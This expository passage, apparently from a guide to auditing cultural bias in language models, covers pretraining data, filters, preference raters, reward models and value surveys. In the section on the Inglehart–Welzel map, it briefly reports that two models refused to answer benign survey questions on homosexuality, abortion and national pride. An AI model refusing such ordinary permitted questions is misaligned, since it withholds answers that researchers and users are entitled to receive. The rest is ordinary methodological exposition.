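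Al Ghussin and colleagues reasonably treat these disagreements as different meanings of "region" rather than errors, but an auditor still has to choose one, and the choice can reverse a finding. By their labels, the largest combination of language and region is English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because British sites often use .uk while American ones mostly use .com. Classifying pages by server location puts the United States first instead. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English collection made from the April 2019 crawl, and found that 51.3% of a sample of its pages sat on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. Many Indian and Nigerian sites rent space on foreign servers, so the true gap is almost certainly smaller.

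Auditors can identify the country of more websites from what site owners write about themselves than from domain endings. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that had an "about" page and searched those pages for place names. It assigned a country to 63.2% of the sites, compared with 10.38% from country-code domain endings alone, and a hand check put the accuracy of the labels at 91%. The method leaves out everyone who does not describe themselves, and it would need new tools for most other languages.

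A region's text can also come from very few websites. In the FineWeb audit, 34% of the language-and-region groups large enough to study drew more than half their documents from a single website. Of these, 83 groups came entirely from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site that publishes machine translations in bulk. Counting those pages as local writing would credit a region with text that nobody there wrote. Reporting the number of websites alongside the number of pages makes this problem visible.

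Region labels are still useful despite the noise. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of topics in Arabic text from Egypt and Morocco and found a distance of 0.079, where 0 means identical. Random halves of the same region's text were almost always less than 0.002 apart. An audit that recorded only "Arabic" would miss this difference.

### What a text is about and who wrote it

*Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) introduced the standard way to find the places a text discusses. A program picks out the names of people, places and organisations, matches each to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, and looks up the associated countries. Albert Einstein, for example, counts for both Germany, where he was born, and the United States, where he died.

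Faisal and colleagues applied this method to datasets for training and testing language software. These are much smaller than pretraining collections, but the steps are the same. In one Swahili dataset, only about 17% of the names belonged to the main Swahili-speaking countries, while the United States and western Europe were overrepresented. Across four question-answering datasets, the size of a country's economy explained just over half of the variation in how often the country came up, and population explained between 27% and 40%. Later work found similar imbalances. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) switched the language of a collection of captioned images and found that different countries appeared, but rich ones still accounted for much of the total. *AtlasNLP* (2026) found that France, Switzerland and Canada accounted for about 63% of the French dataset records that named a country,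 which leaves little for French-speaking Africa.

Gaps in Wikidata can also distort the count. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that, of the entries for people it studied, 68.2% had a name in German, 18.2% in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. A program that searches Hindi text for names in Hindi script will miss most people whose entries lack a Hindi name. It may then find mainly people famous enough abroad to have one, which would make the text look more foreign than it is.

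Sahu and colleagues asked a language model to label the places instead. Its labels agreed closely with those of human readers in six of seven language groups, scoring 0.85 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was much lower, from 0.11 to 0.61, on whether a text was cultural and in what way, and the human readers often disagreed with one another too. The FineWeb audit had the same problem, with automatic labels for cultural topics matching the readers' agreed answer only 22.4% of the time. An auditor can therefore report with some confidence which countries a collection discusses, but should treat any percentage of "cultural content" as rough. With that caveat, Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages to a collection kept adding places but soon stopped raising the cultural share.

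Authorship is the hardest thing to establish, and current audits mostly identify only the type of publisher. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched FineWeb-2 against a list of state media outlets. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen ones and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese, where other web text dilutes their share. A few government outlets can therefore supply much of a model's training text in a small language. Counting Uyghur pages would show that the language is present, but not whether its speakers' own opinions are.

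Machines produced some of the text. The website with the most text in C4 was Google's patent archive, and more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japanese. Google had machine-translated many of these into English. Since then, machine-written text has spread unevenly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that AI-written or AI-edited text was less common on bilingual pages than on English-only ones, by 2.2 percentage points in February 2023 and 12.7 points in August 2026. The detectors work better in some languages than in others, so an auditor should not use the overall non-English figure for any particular language.

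### How a filter removes people without naming them

To keep offensive text out of C4, its developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. The list does not mention any group of people, but some of its words are slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, and others, such as "sex", appear in ordinary writing about health, law and relationships. The filter therefore removes more of the pages written by groups who use these words more often, or about groups whom people discuss in those terms.

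Dodge and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the collection with and without this filter. Only about 31% of the deleted pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. The filter was most likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of that small sample matched what the developers wanted to remove, but the filter also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

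The researchers also used a program trained on tweets to sort pages by dialect. The filter deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. This reduced the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English by 38%. African American English made up just 0.07% of the finished collection, but the filter was not the main reason. The deletion rates imply that the share would have been only about 0.11% without it. The rest of the shortfall may have arisen earlier, in the crawl or in the rule that a page must be English with 99% certainty, or the program may have failed to recognise the dialect in longer texts. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an audit of every stage.

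A quality filter scores pages by their resemblance to chosen sources, which can also disadvantage groups that the filter doesn't explicitly target. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. That filter compared the words and phrases on each page with those in Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had recommended.

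The researchers then used the filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The filter favored articles from larger schools and from wealthy, educated, urban areas even though it had no information about where an article came from, probably because schools with more money produce writing closer to professional journalism. The newspapers all used the same website template, so they are not a representative sample of American schools. The researchers also found that the scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary prizes.

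Lucy and colleagues extended the test to ten quality and language filters that developers had used. The subjects a filter favoured depended on the sources chosen to build it. Filters built on links from Reddit or Wikipedia favoured news, while one built on Wikipedia articles favoured research and film. Unexpectedly, pages by individuals were generally more likely to be kept than pages by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores.

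Geographic differences were largest for the filters meant to keep only English. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pages, one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to discard an English-language page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. After reading the rejected passages, they attributed this to the detector misclassifying English full of local names as another language and giving lower scores to pages with the same content in English and Chinese. Their sample already excluded pages that another detector had scored below 50% English, so the real losses may be larger.

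These studies mostly test one filter at a time, while developers apply several in a row. If each of five filters keeps 95% of one region's pages and 90% of another's, 77% of the first region's pages remain at the end, compared with 59% of the second's. The auditor should record the fraction of each group's pages that every filter kept. Someone who knows the language should also read a sample of the discarded pages, since a region may lose more pages simply because it had more spam.

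### When the developer discloses nothing

Most of this auditing is impossible for closed models. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) lists what developers had disclosed about the training data for several models. Meta reported that 89.7% of Llama 2's training text was in English, the French company Mistral had not disclosed the mix of languages in its data, and OpenAI had not published details of the data for GPT-4.

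An auditor can use Common Crawl as a rough stand-in for a model's training text. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that the quality of translation into a language had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that language's share of Common Crawl. The archive is therefore a fair guide to which languages are scarce in a typical model's training text, but it is a poor guide to any one model because developers can buy extra text or give a small language more weight.

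The model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is another hint about the training text, and outsiders can often test it by counting the tokens in a passage and its translation. If the passage takes four times as many tokens in Tamil as in English, Tamil was probably scarce in the text used to build the tokenizer. Developers sometimes train the model on a different mix of text, so this ratio can't be converted into Tamil's share of the training data.

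Neither method can show what a filter removed, which websites supplied the text in a given language, or whether people wrote it. The auditor has to ask the developer for this information. A table of page counts by language and region, before and after each filter, would answer many of these questions, and the developer could provide it without releasing any documents. If the developer refuses, the auditor should record the composition of the pretraining text as unknown.

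## Auditing fine-tuning and preference data

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so an auditor can examine them more closely. CulturaX has 7.18 billion documents, while UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, has about 64,000 prompts. The auditor checks what the prompts and answers are about, and who wrote or rated them. Both checks are needed because a dataset full of questions about Indian weddings can still teach a model to give American advice if the raters preferred it.

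### What the prompts are about

Sahu and colleagues tagged 5.6 million items from ten datasets to find out how much cultural content appears at each stage of training. Cohere's Command A model labelled each item's subject, the task the user wanted done, the place the item concerned and its cultural content. A separate program identified the language.

The culture tag had seven values. Four were knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias, the categories AlKhamissi and colleagues used to sort benchmarks. A fifth, "general culture", covered looser connections, such as adding up the cost of a wedding in rupees. The other two were "no culture" and "unspecified". Some boundaries are debatable. For example, the tagging instructions count a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean as cultural, but not "Tell me about Mount Everest".

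| Dataset | Training stage | Items with cultural content | Items about mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | 0.07% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% | 42% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% | 4% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning for reasoning | 0.8% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues call this pattern a "culture funnel" and describe a consistent decline through the stages, but UltraFeedback has a higher share than Dolci, so the totals do not fall at every step. Differences in the amount of mathematics probably explain much of the variation among the three later datasets. Different teams built the four datasets, so the figures do not follow a single model through its training.

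The largest drop, from 65% to 12%, compares the tagger's results on whole documents in CulturaX with its results on only the users' prompts in the later datasets. A long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line question is. The human check did not cover web pages. It used 100 prompts from the community-written Aya dataset and three annotators for each language. Their agreement on the culture tag ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, out of a possible 1, so counting by hand would not have produced a firm figure either.

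An auditor can work out how much of the drop comes from the change in subjects by keeping CulturaX's mix of subjects but giving each subject the cultural share it has in Dolci. CulturaX's sample has 113,290 documents on the humanities and arts, of which 88% have a cultural tag. At Dolci's rate for that subject, 49%, the number with a tag would fall from about 100,000 to 55,500. Repeating this for all 11 subjects gives about 222,000 cultural items out of 860,000, or 26%. The cultural share would therefore have fallen from 65% to 26% even if the mix of subjects had stayed the same. The shift towards subjects such as mathematics accounts for the remaining 14 points.

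The reverse calculation applies CulturaX's rates to Dolci's mix of subjects. It gives 35%, which attributes 30 of the 53 points to the change in subjects. In both calculations, the subject mix explains only part of the fall. The rest could be a real loss of cultural content within each subject or a result of comparing documents with prompts. Tagging single paragraphs of web text, cut to the length of a typical prompt, would help distinguish between these explanations.

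Comparing prompts with prompts is fairer. In ShareLM, a collection of user-submitted conversations, 24% of items had a cultural tag, twice the share in Dolci. If the data should match what people ask chatbots, Dolci has about half as much cultural content as it should. The true shortfall may be larger, because the researchers left Dolci's coding and tool-use sections out of the sample. However, people who share their conversations may not be typical users.

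The place labels show which countries the cultural items concern. India ranked first in both CulturaX and Dolci, while only one African and one South American location made the top 50 in CulturaX. Sampling CulturaX by language probably raised India's rank there, since India has many languages. Translation does not fix this kind of imbalance because it adds languages but no new places. Developers often make multilingual mathematics data this way, by translating English problems.

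A more serious gap for a cultural audit is that nobody tagged the answers. Sahu and colleagues assumed that an adequate answer to a cultural prompt would also be cultural. But the eldest child's dilemma names no country, so a tagger could easily mark it "no culture", and the answer would still teach the model how to rank a career against a duty to parents. In the pooled datasets, 19% of requests for practical guidance had a cultural tag. A cultural default is most likely to go unnoticed in the other 81%. An auditor should sample the answers to these untagged requests and ask readers from several countries to mark any advice that would seem odd in their own country.

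Counting the languages in fine-tuning data can reveal some that developers didn't intend to include. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that about 13% of the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, which its developers had meant to be English, was in other languages, mostly because it included conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. After training on this data, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. UltraChat, the fine-tuning data for another model, Zephyr, was 99.9% English, and Zephyr got worse at answering questions in six of the nine languages. The two models also started from different base models, so the language mix may not be the only cause of the difference.

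### Who rated the answers

Older preference datasets often contain almost no information about the raters. Anthropic's HH dataset, released in 2022, has 169,352 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made these comparisons, and that 28 of them made most of the comparisons. The published data do not show which rater made each choice. Two later datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link each choice to an anonymised rater.

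| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| In languages other than English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Typical comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Choices linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports how people born in 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The raters were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and paid £9 an hour. They first answered a survey about their background and values, describing their ethnicity and religion in their own words. They then talked to chatbots about everyday matters, their values and subjects that divide their communities. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the rater scored every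 answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good.

PRISM's researchers matched their British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate recruitments elsewhere. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, as they acknowledge, and everyone in it speaks English. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, also criticizes PRISM's Western lean. A Nigerian rater in PRISM is an English-speaking online worker, so an auditor should not treat that person's scores as representative of Nigeria.

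The ranking of the 21 models changed with the raters' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the rankings also changed considerably between random groups of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when some raters choose a model for everyone. In the American sample, a panel of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but its choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the white panel. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the few answers they saw, so any single choice leaves many people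 with a model they like less.

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast, and picked one of four answers to each. Three answers differed in their values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

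The values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. The researchers suggest that the countries differed little because the requests were mundane, whereas the scales came from questions about matters such as God and abortion.

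The main analysis left out every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, so its result misses a national difference. Americans picked that answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. The model's usual answer therefore suited Americans much better than Indians. The survey can't show whether this was because of the answer's values, style or translation.

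The raters for the dataset itself came from the same five countries and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The repeated prompts are especially useful to an auditor because each has ten or more raters, whose preferences the auditor can compare directly. When each prompt has only one rater, an Indian and an American may appear to prefer different kinds of answer simply because they asked different questions.

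### When models write or judge the answers

Raters can only choose from the answers they are shown, which other models usually wrote. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

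A model's answers to the same request often seem to leave out some values. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge the values in the replies. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none on the traditional side, or none on the survival side. In English, the models' answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. That figure excludes choices of the default answer, so it probably understates how many people are content with what models usually write. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values, so the language in which a developer generates answers can change the values they express.

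Collecting answers from many models did little to widen the range of values to choose from. The researchers tried to train two Llama models towards each end of the two scales, using PRISM's prompts. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained versions only about half the time. When a single model was told to represent diverse values and wrote all four answers together, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so these figures do not show that people would notice the change. They do suggest that using a pool of 24 models for Apertus 1.5's preference data does not guarantee varied values.

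An auditor can count how many of the sets of answers shown to raters offer a real alternative. If no answer in 80 of 100 sets about family duties favours staying with one's parents, the ratings of those 80 sets provide no evidence about whether the raters would have preferred that advice.

Some developers use a language model instead of human raters to judge preference data. Ryan and colleagues studied four chat models, and GPT-4 had supplied the preference judgements for three of them. People rated the answers for the fourth, Llama 2 Chat, but Meta kept that data private. Post-training moved the models' survey answers closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. On a word-guessing task, the models improved for American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1. Most of that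 gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, so the preference judgements were not the main cause.

### Auditing the reward model

Many developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. An auditor with access to the reward model can give it two answers that differ only in a cultural detail and compare the scores, which is quicker than waiting to see what the chatbot learns.

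A reward model's scores reflect the language model it was built from as well as its raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every possible reply of one word or word fragment. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model from each family. The Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". The researchers found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma base models. One-word answers are very different from advice about ageing parents, but an auditor should still record the reward model's base model as well as its raters.

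Different reward models can also favour the same groups' opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American survey respondents in 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Describing a target group in the prompt did not correct the bias. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education, which is not the group that critics of WEIRD bias would expect. This may be partly due to the method, which turns the scores for each question's options into percentages. A reward model that scores all the options alike will therefore appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

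Cultural knowledge needs a separate test. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 8,576 sets of four answers to test reward models on ten cultures, each represented by one language. Only one answer in each set fitted the culture, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%, with 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic, and questions about values were the hardest. In weaker models, removing the name of a culture from an answer, or changing the answer's language, affected scores more than replacing the custom it described. A chatbot trained with such a model could mention Japan often but get Japanese customs wrong.

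The evidence conflicts on whether a reward model's bias reaches the chatbot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 different reward models, and the reward models that scored better on a cultural test produced chatbots that did better on three other cultural tests. Ryan and colleagues put 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, to the reward model used to train a chatbot called Starling. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched American public opinion in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, but the chatbot did not adopt that ranking.

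Ryan and colleagues' explanation is that the preference training probably didn't include questions of this kind, so the reward model never scored answers to them. If so, the auditor should compare the reward model's biases with the subjects of the training prompts. A bias about family duties matters more if thousands of those prompts are requests for family advice. Even after this comparison, the auditor still needs to test the finished chatbot.

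A single overall score can hide opposite faults. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, and that these tendencies cancelled out in the overall score. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly sometimes preferred an irrelevant answer to a coherent one containing a stereotype. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also found biases towards certain identity groups, and large differences between models trained for similar purposes. Auditors should therefore not generalise from one reward model to another.

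Training data written by other models could add a further bias if a reward model learns to favour the style of the model that wrote it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that similarity to a particular model's style accounted, on average, for about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers, though the figure was between 4% and 16% for some individual models.

### The record a developer should keep

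Suppose ten people rate two answers to the eldest child's dilemma, and six prefer "take the job" while four prefer "stay". Many datasets would store only the majority choice. If the four were the only Indian raters, the developer has discarded everything the exercise revealed about Indian preferences, and no later audit can recover it.

Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described its raters in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but that most developers of human preference datasets since then have not followed suit. A useful record need not be long. At a minimum, the developer should keep:

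- How it recruited and paid the raters, and how many came from each country and language, with their age, gender, education and religion where they agreed to give them.
- An anonymous code for each rater and the number of judgements that person made, so that an auditor can see whether a few people dominate.
- The exact instructions in every language, including any definition of a good answer.
- Who or what wrote each prompt and answer, with the model version, settings and any instruction to vary the answers.
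- Every individual judgement, including ties and refusals to choose, as well as any combined label.
- A set of prompts that several raters from each main group have judged, with the level of agreement within and between groups.
- For a model judge or reward model, its version, its base model, its instructions and its agreement with human raters from each group.

Some of this information is sensitive because a rater's religion, age and country may identify them in a small sample, especially alongside what they wrote about abortion or politics. The developer can publish totals for broad groups and show the full record to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, if the raters consented to this when they signed up.

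## Comparing a model's stated values with population surveys

Survey researchers have asked people in more than a hundred countries about God, abortion, authority and trust, so the simplest way to test a finished chatbot's values is to ask it the same questions. The auditor chooses the questions and asks the model each one in several wordings, without naming a culture. They then convert the answers to scores and measure how far these are from each population's scores.

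### Ten questions and a map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the stated values of five versions of OpenAI's GPT, released between 2020 and 2024, with population surveys. The models are old now, but later audits still build on its method.

They used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on the two scales that Zhang, Milli and colleagues borrowed for their preference survey. *Inglehart's values*, a list of the survey items, shows that the scale from traditional to secular-rational values uses the questions about abortion, national pride, respect for authority, the importance of God and the qualities people want children to learn. The scale from survival to self-expression values uses those about happiness, trust, signing petitions, homosexuality and political priorities.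 The human answers came from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together cover 112 countries and territories. Five of these lacked valid answers to at least one question, leaving 107.

The prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. Because the wording might affect the answers, the researchers averaged results across ten versions, including "typical person" and "world citizen". GPT-3 received only one version because it was discontinued too early. The instruction names no country, but it asks about people in general rather than for the model's own view. A model that followed this instruction literally should land near the middle of the map.

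The ten questions have different answer scales, so the auditor standardises the answers by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If people rate the importance of God at 7 on average with a standard deviation of 2, a model's answer of 5 becomes −1. Tao and colleagues then combined the standardised answers using principal component analysis, which weights the questions so that two scores capture as much of the difference between countries as possible. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) more simply takes an equal-weight average for each scale. Either way, the auditor must treat people's and models' answers the same way.

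The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is the length of the straight line between them:

distance = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

Suppose a model scores 2.0 on self-expression and 1.0 on secularism, which puts it at (2.0, 1.0). Country A is at (1.4, 0.2), so the differences are 0.6 and 0.8 and the distance is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. Country B is at (−1.0, −3.0), so the differences are 3 and 4 and the distance is 5.0. A third country at (2.0, 2.0) would also be 1.0 away, but it is more secular than the model, while Country A is less secular. The auditor should therefore report the coordinates along with the distance.

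GPT-4o's stated values were close to survey responses in Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and far from those in Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five GPT versions were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. All favoured self-expression, but their positions on the secular scale varied, with no trend over time. Telling GPT-4o which country to answer for reduced the distance for 71% of places.

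Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese ones. They could not place two models on the map because Llama3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half.

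The exact positions are much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad put GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini at (6.05, −1.72). The distance between them is 3.05, about three-quarters of the distance that Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4. An auditor can say with some confidence that these models lean towards self-expression, but the method is far too imprecise to support a claim like "GPT-4o has Finnish values".

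### Comparing whole distributions

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compare the full spread of a model's answers with that of each country's respondents, whereas a point on the map shows only a country's averages. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they record the probability that the model gives to every option and the share of each country's respondents who chose it. They then score how similar the two distributions are and average the scores over all the questions.

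The table shows why this matters, using invented answers to a real survey question about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

| | Agree strongly (1) | Agree (2) | Neither (3) | Disagree (4) | Disagree strongly (5) | Average | Similarity | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 3.0 | | |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
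| Model B | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Model A matches the country's average exactly, although most of its answers are ones nobody in the country gave. Model B misses the average by 0.4 but reproduces the split in opinion fairly well.

The similarity column is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, the measure that Durmus and colleagues chose. If P is the country's distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, then:

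distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

For Model A, M is 20%, 10%, 40%, 10% and 20%. Options where P and Q are equal add nothing to either sum. The country's 40% at each end is twice M, and log₂ 2 is 1, so the first sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Model A's 80% in the middle is also twice M, so the second sum is 0.8. The distance is √0.8, or 0.89, and the similarity is 0.11.

This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country agreed strongly, a model that always answered "agree" would get a similarity of 0, the same as one that always answered "disagree strongly". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the country's. For Model A, 80% of the answers would have to move two steps each, an average of 1.6 steps. Dividing by the maximum of four gives a distance of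 0.40. Wasserstein is better for a scale of agreement, while Jensen–Shannon suits options with no natural order, such as a list of political priorities.

Durmus and colleagues tested one model, built by their employer, Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were far more one-sided than any public's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Calling the model's answer American would be misleading, since two-fifths of Americans chose the other option.

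An auditor with only black-box access can ask a survey question many times and count the answers, but 20 repetitions give only a rough distribution. Newer audits use the same surveys with current models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its settings include English for Britain, Kenya and the United States, which helps separate the effect of country from that of language.

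### Scoring advice against a survey

Jeripity Venkata compared survey answers with advice because few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. The audit covered the ten dilemmas described earlier, ten countries and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). For the United States, each model received the dilemmas once, in English and with no country named. For each of the other nine countries, it received three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. This produced 840 answers.

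Two model judges scored each answer's individualism from 1 to 5, and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a score for public opinion in the relevant country, taken from the World Values Survey. The advice scored higher than the survey by an average of 0.76 points, with gaps of 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it scored 0.43 points lower, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of a group-minded society.

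These figures only partly reflect default behaviour, since 540 of the 840 prompts named the user's country. Also, Nigeria's local-language version is in English, so without a country name it is identical to the American one and doesn't indicate that the user is Nigerian.

The checks on the judges were weak. No person scored any of the answers. The scores from the two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, had a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Even high agreement would not have ruled out a shared bias. The judges' instructions also named the user's country, so a stereotype of Japan could have influenced how a judge scored the advice.

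The survey scores have more serious problems. The paper matches each dilemma to a numbered survey question, but four of its five labels do not fit the World Values Survey's master questionnaire:

| Question number | Label in the audit | Subject in the questionnaire | Dilemmas affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government | 3 |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | 1 |
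| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Greater respect for authority | 2 |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | 2 |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | 2 |

The numbers may be misprints. If they are right, the audit compared eight of its ten dilemmas with unsuitable questions. It compared the eldest child's dilemma with opinions about male executives, although Q38 in the same questionnaire, about caring for parents, is a much better match.

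Each of the five questions has at least one country with an impossible average of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, like the 5.00 for Germany mentioned earlier. According to the paper, these averages really do fall at the ends of the answer scales, but more likely the calculation stretched the range of national averages to fit the scale from 1 to 5. If so, 5.00 would mean "highest among the countries" rather than "strongly individualist", and subtracting it from a judge's score would make little sense.

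The reversal for Japan comes almost entirely from these survey scores. Advice averaged 3.68 for Japan and 3.91 for Nigeria, a small difference, while survey scores averaged 4.11 and 2.05. On four of the ten dilemmas Japan's survey score was 5.00, so no advice could have counted as more individualist than the Japanese public. This audit is therefore poor evidence that the models hold stereotypes about Japan, though they may well do so.

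The raw scores are more useful. The average advice score was above the midpoint of 3 for every country, from 3.04 for India to about 4.2 for Germany and the United States. The individualist lean therefore doesn't depend on the survey matching, but the scores come from two unvalidated judges. How far the advice departs from local opinion is still unknown.

### Chinese and Western models

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Chinese models answer like Chinese people, as they should if models simply absorb their developers' national values. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities. Each model answered 20 times, in English and in Chinese.

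The researchers compared the answers by cosine similarity, which treats each set of answers as an arrow and measures the angle between them. They first standardised each person's and each model's ratings, so the measure reflects which items someone rates above or below their own average and is not affected by a tendency to give high or low ratings overall.

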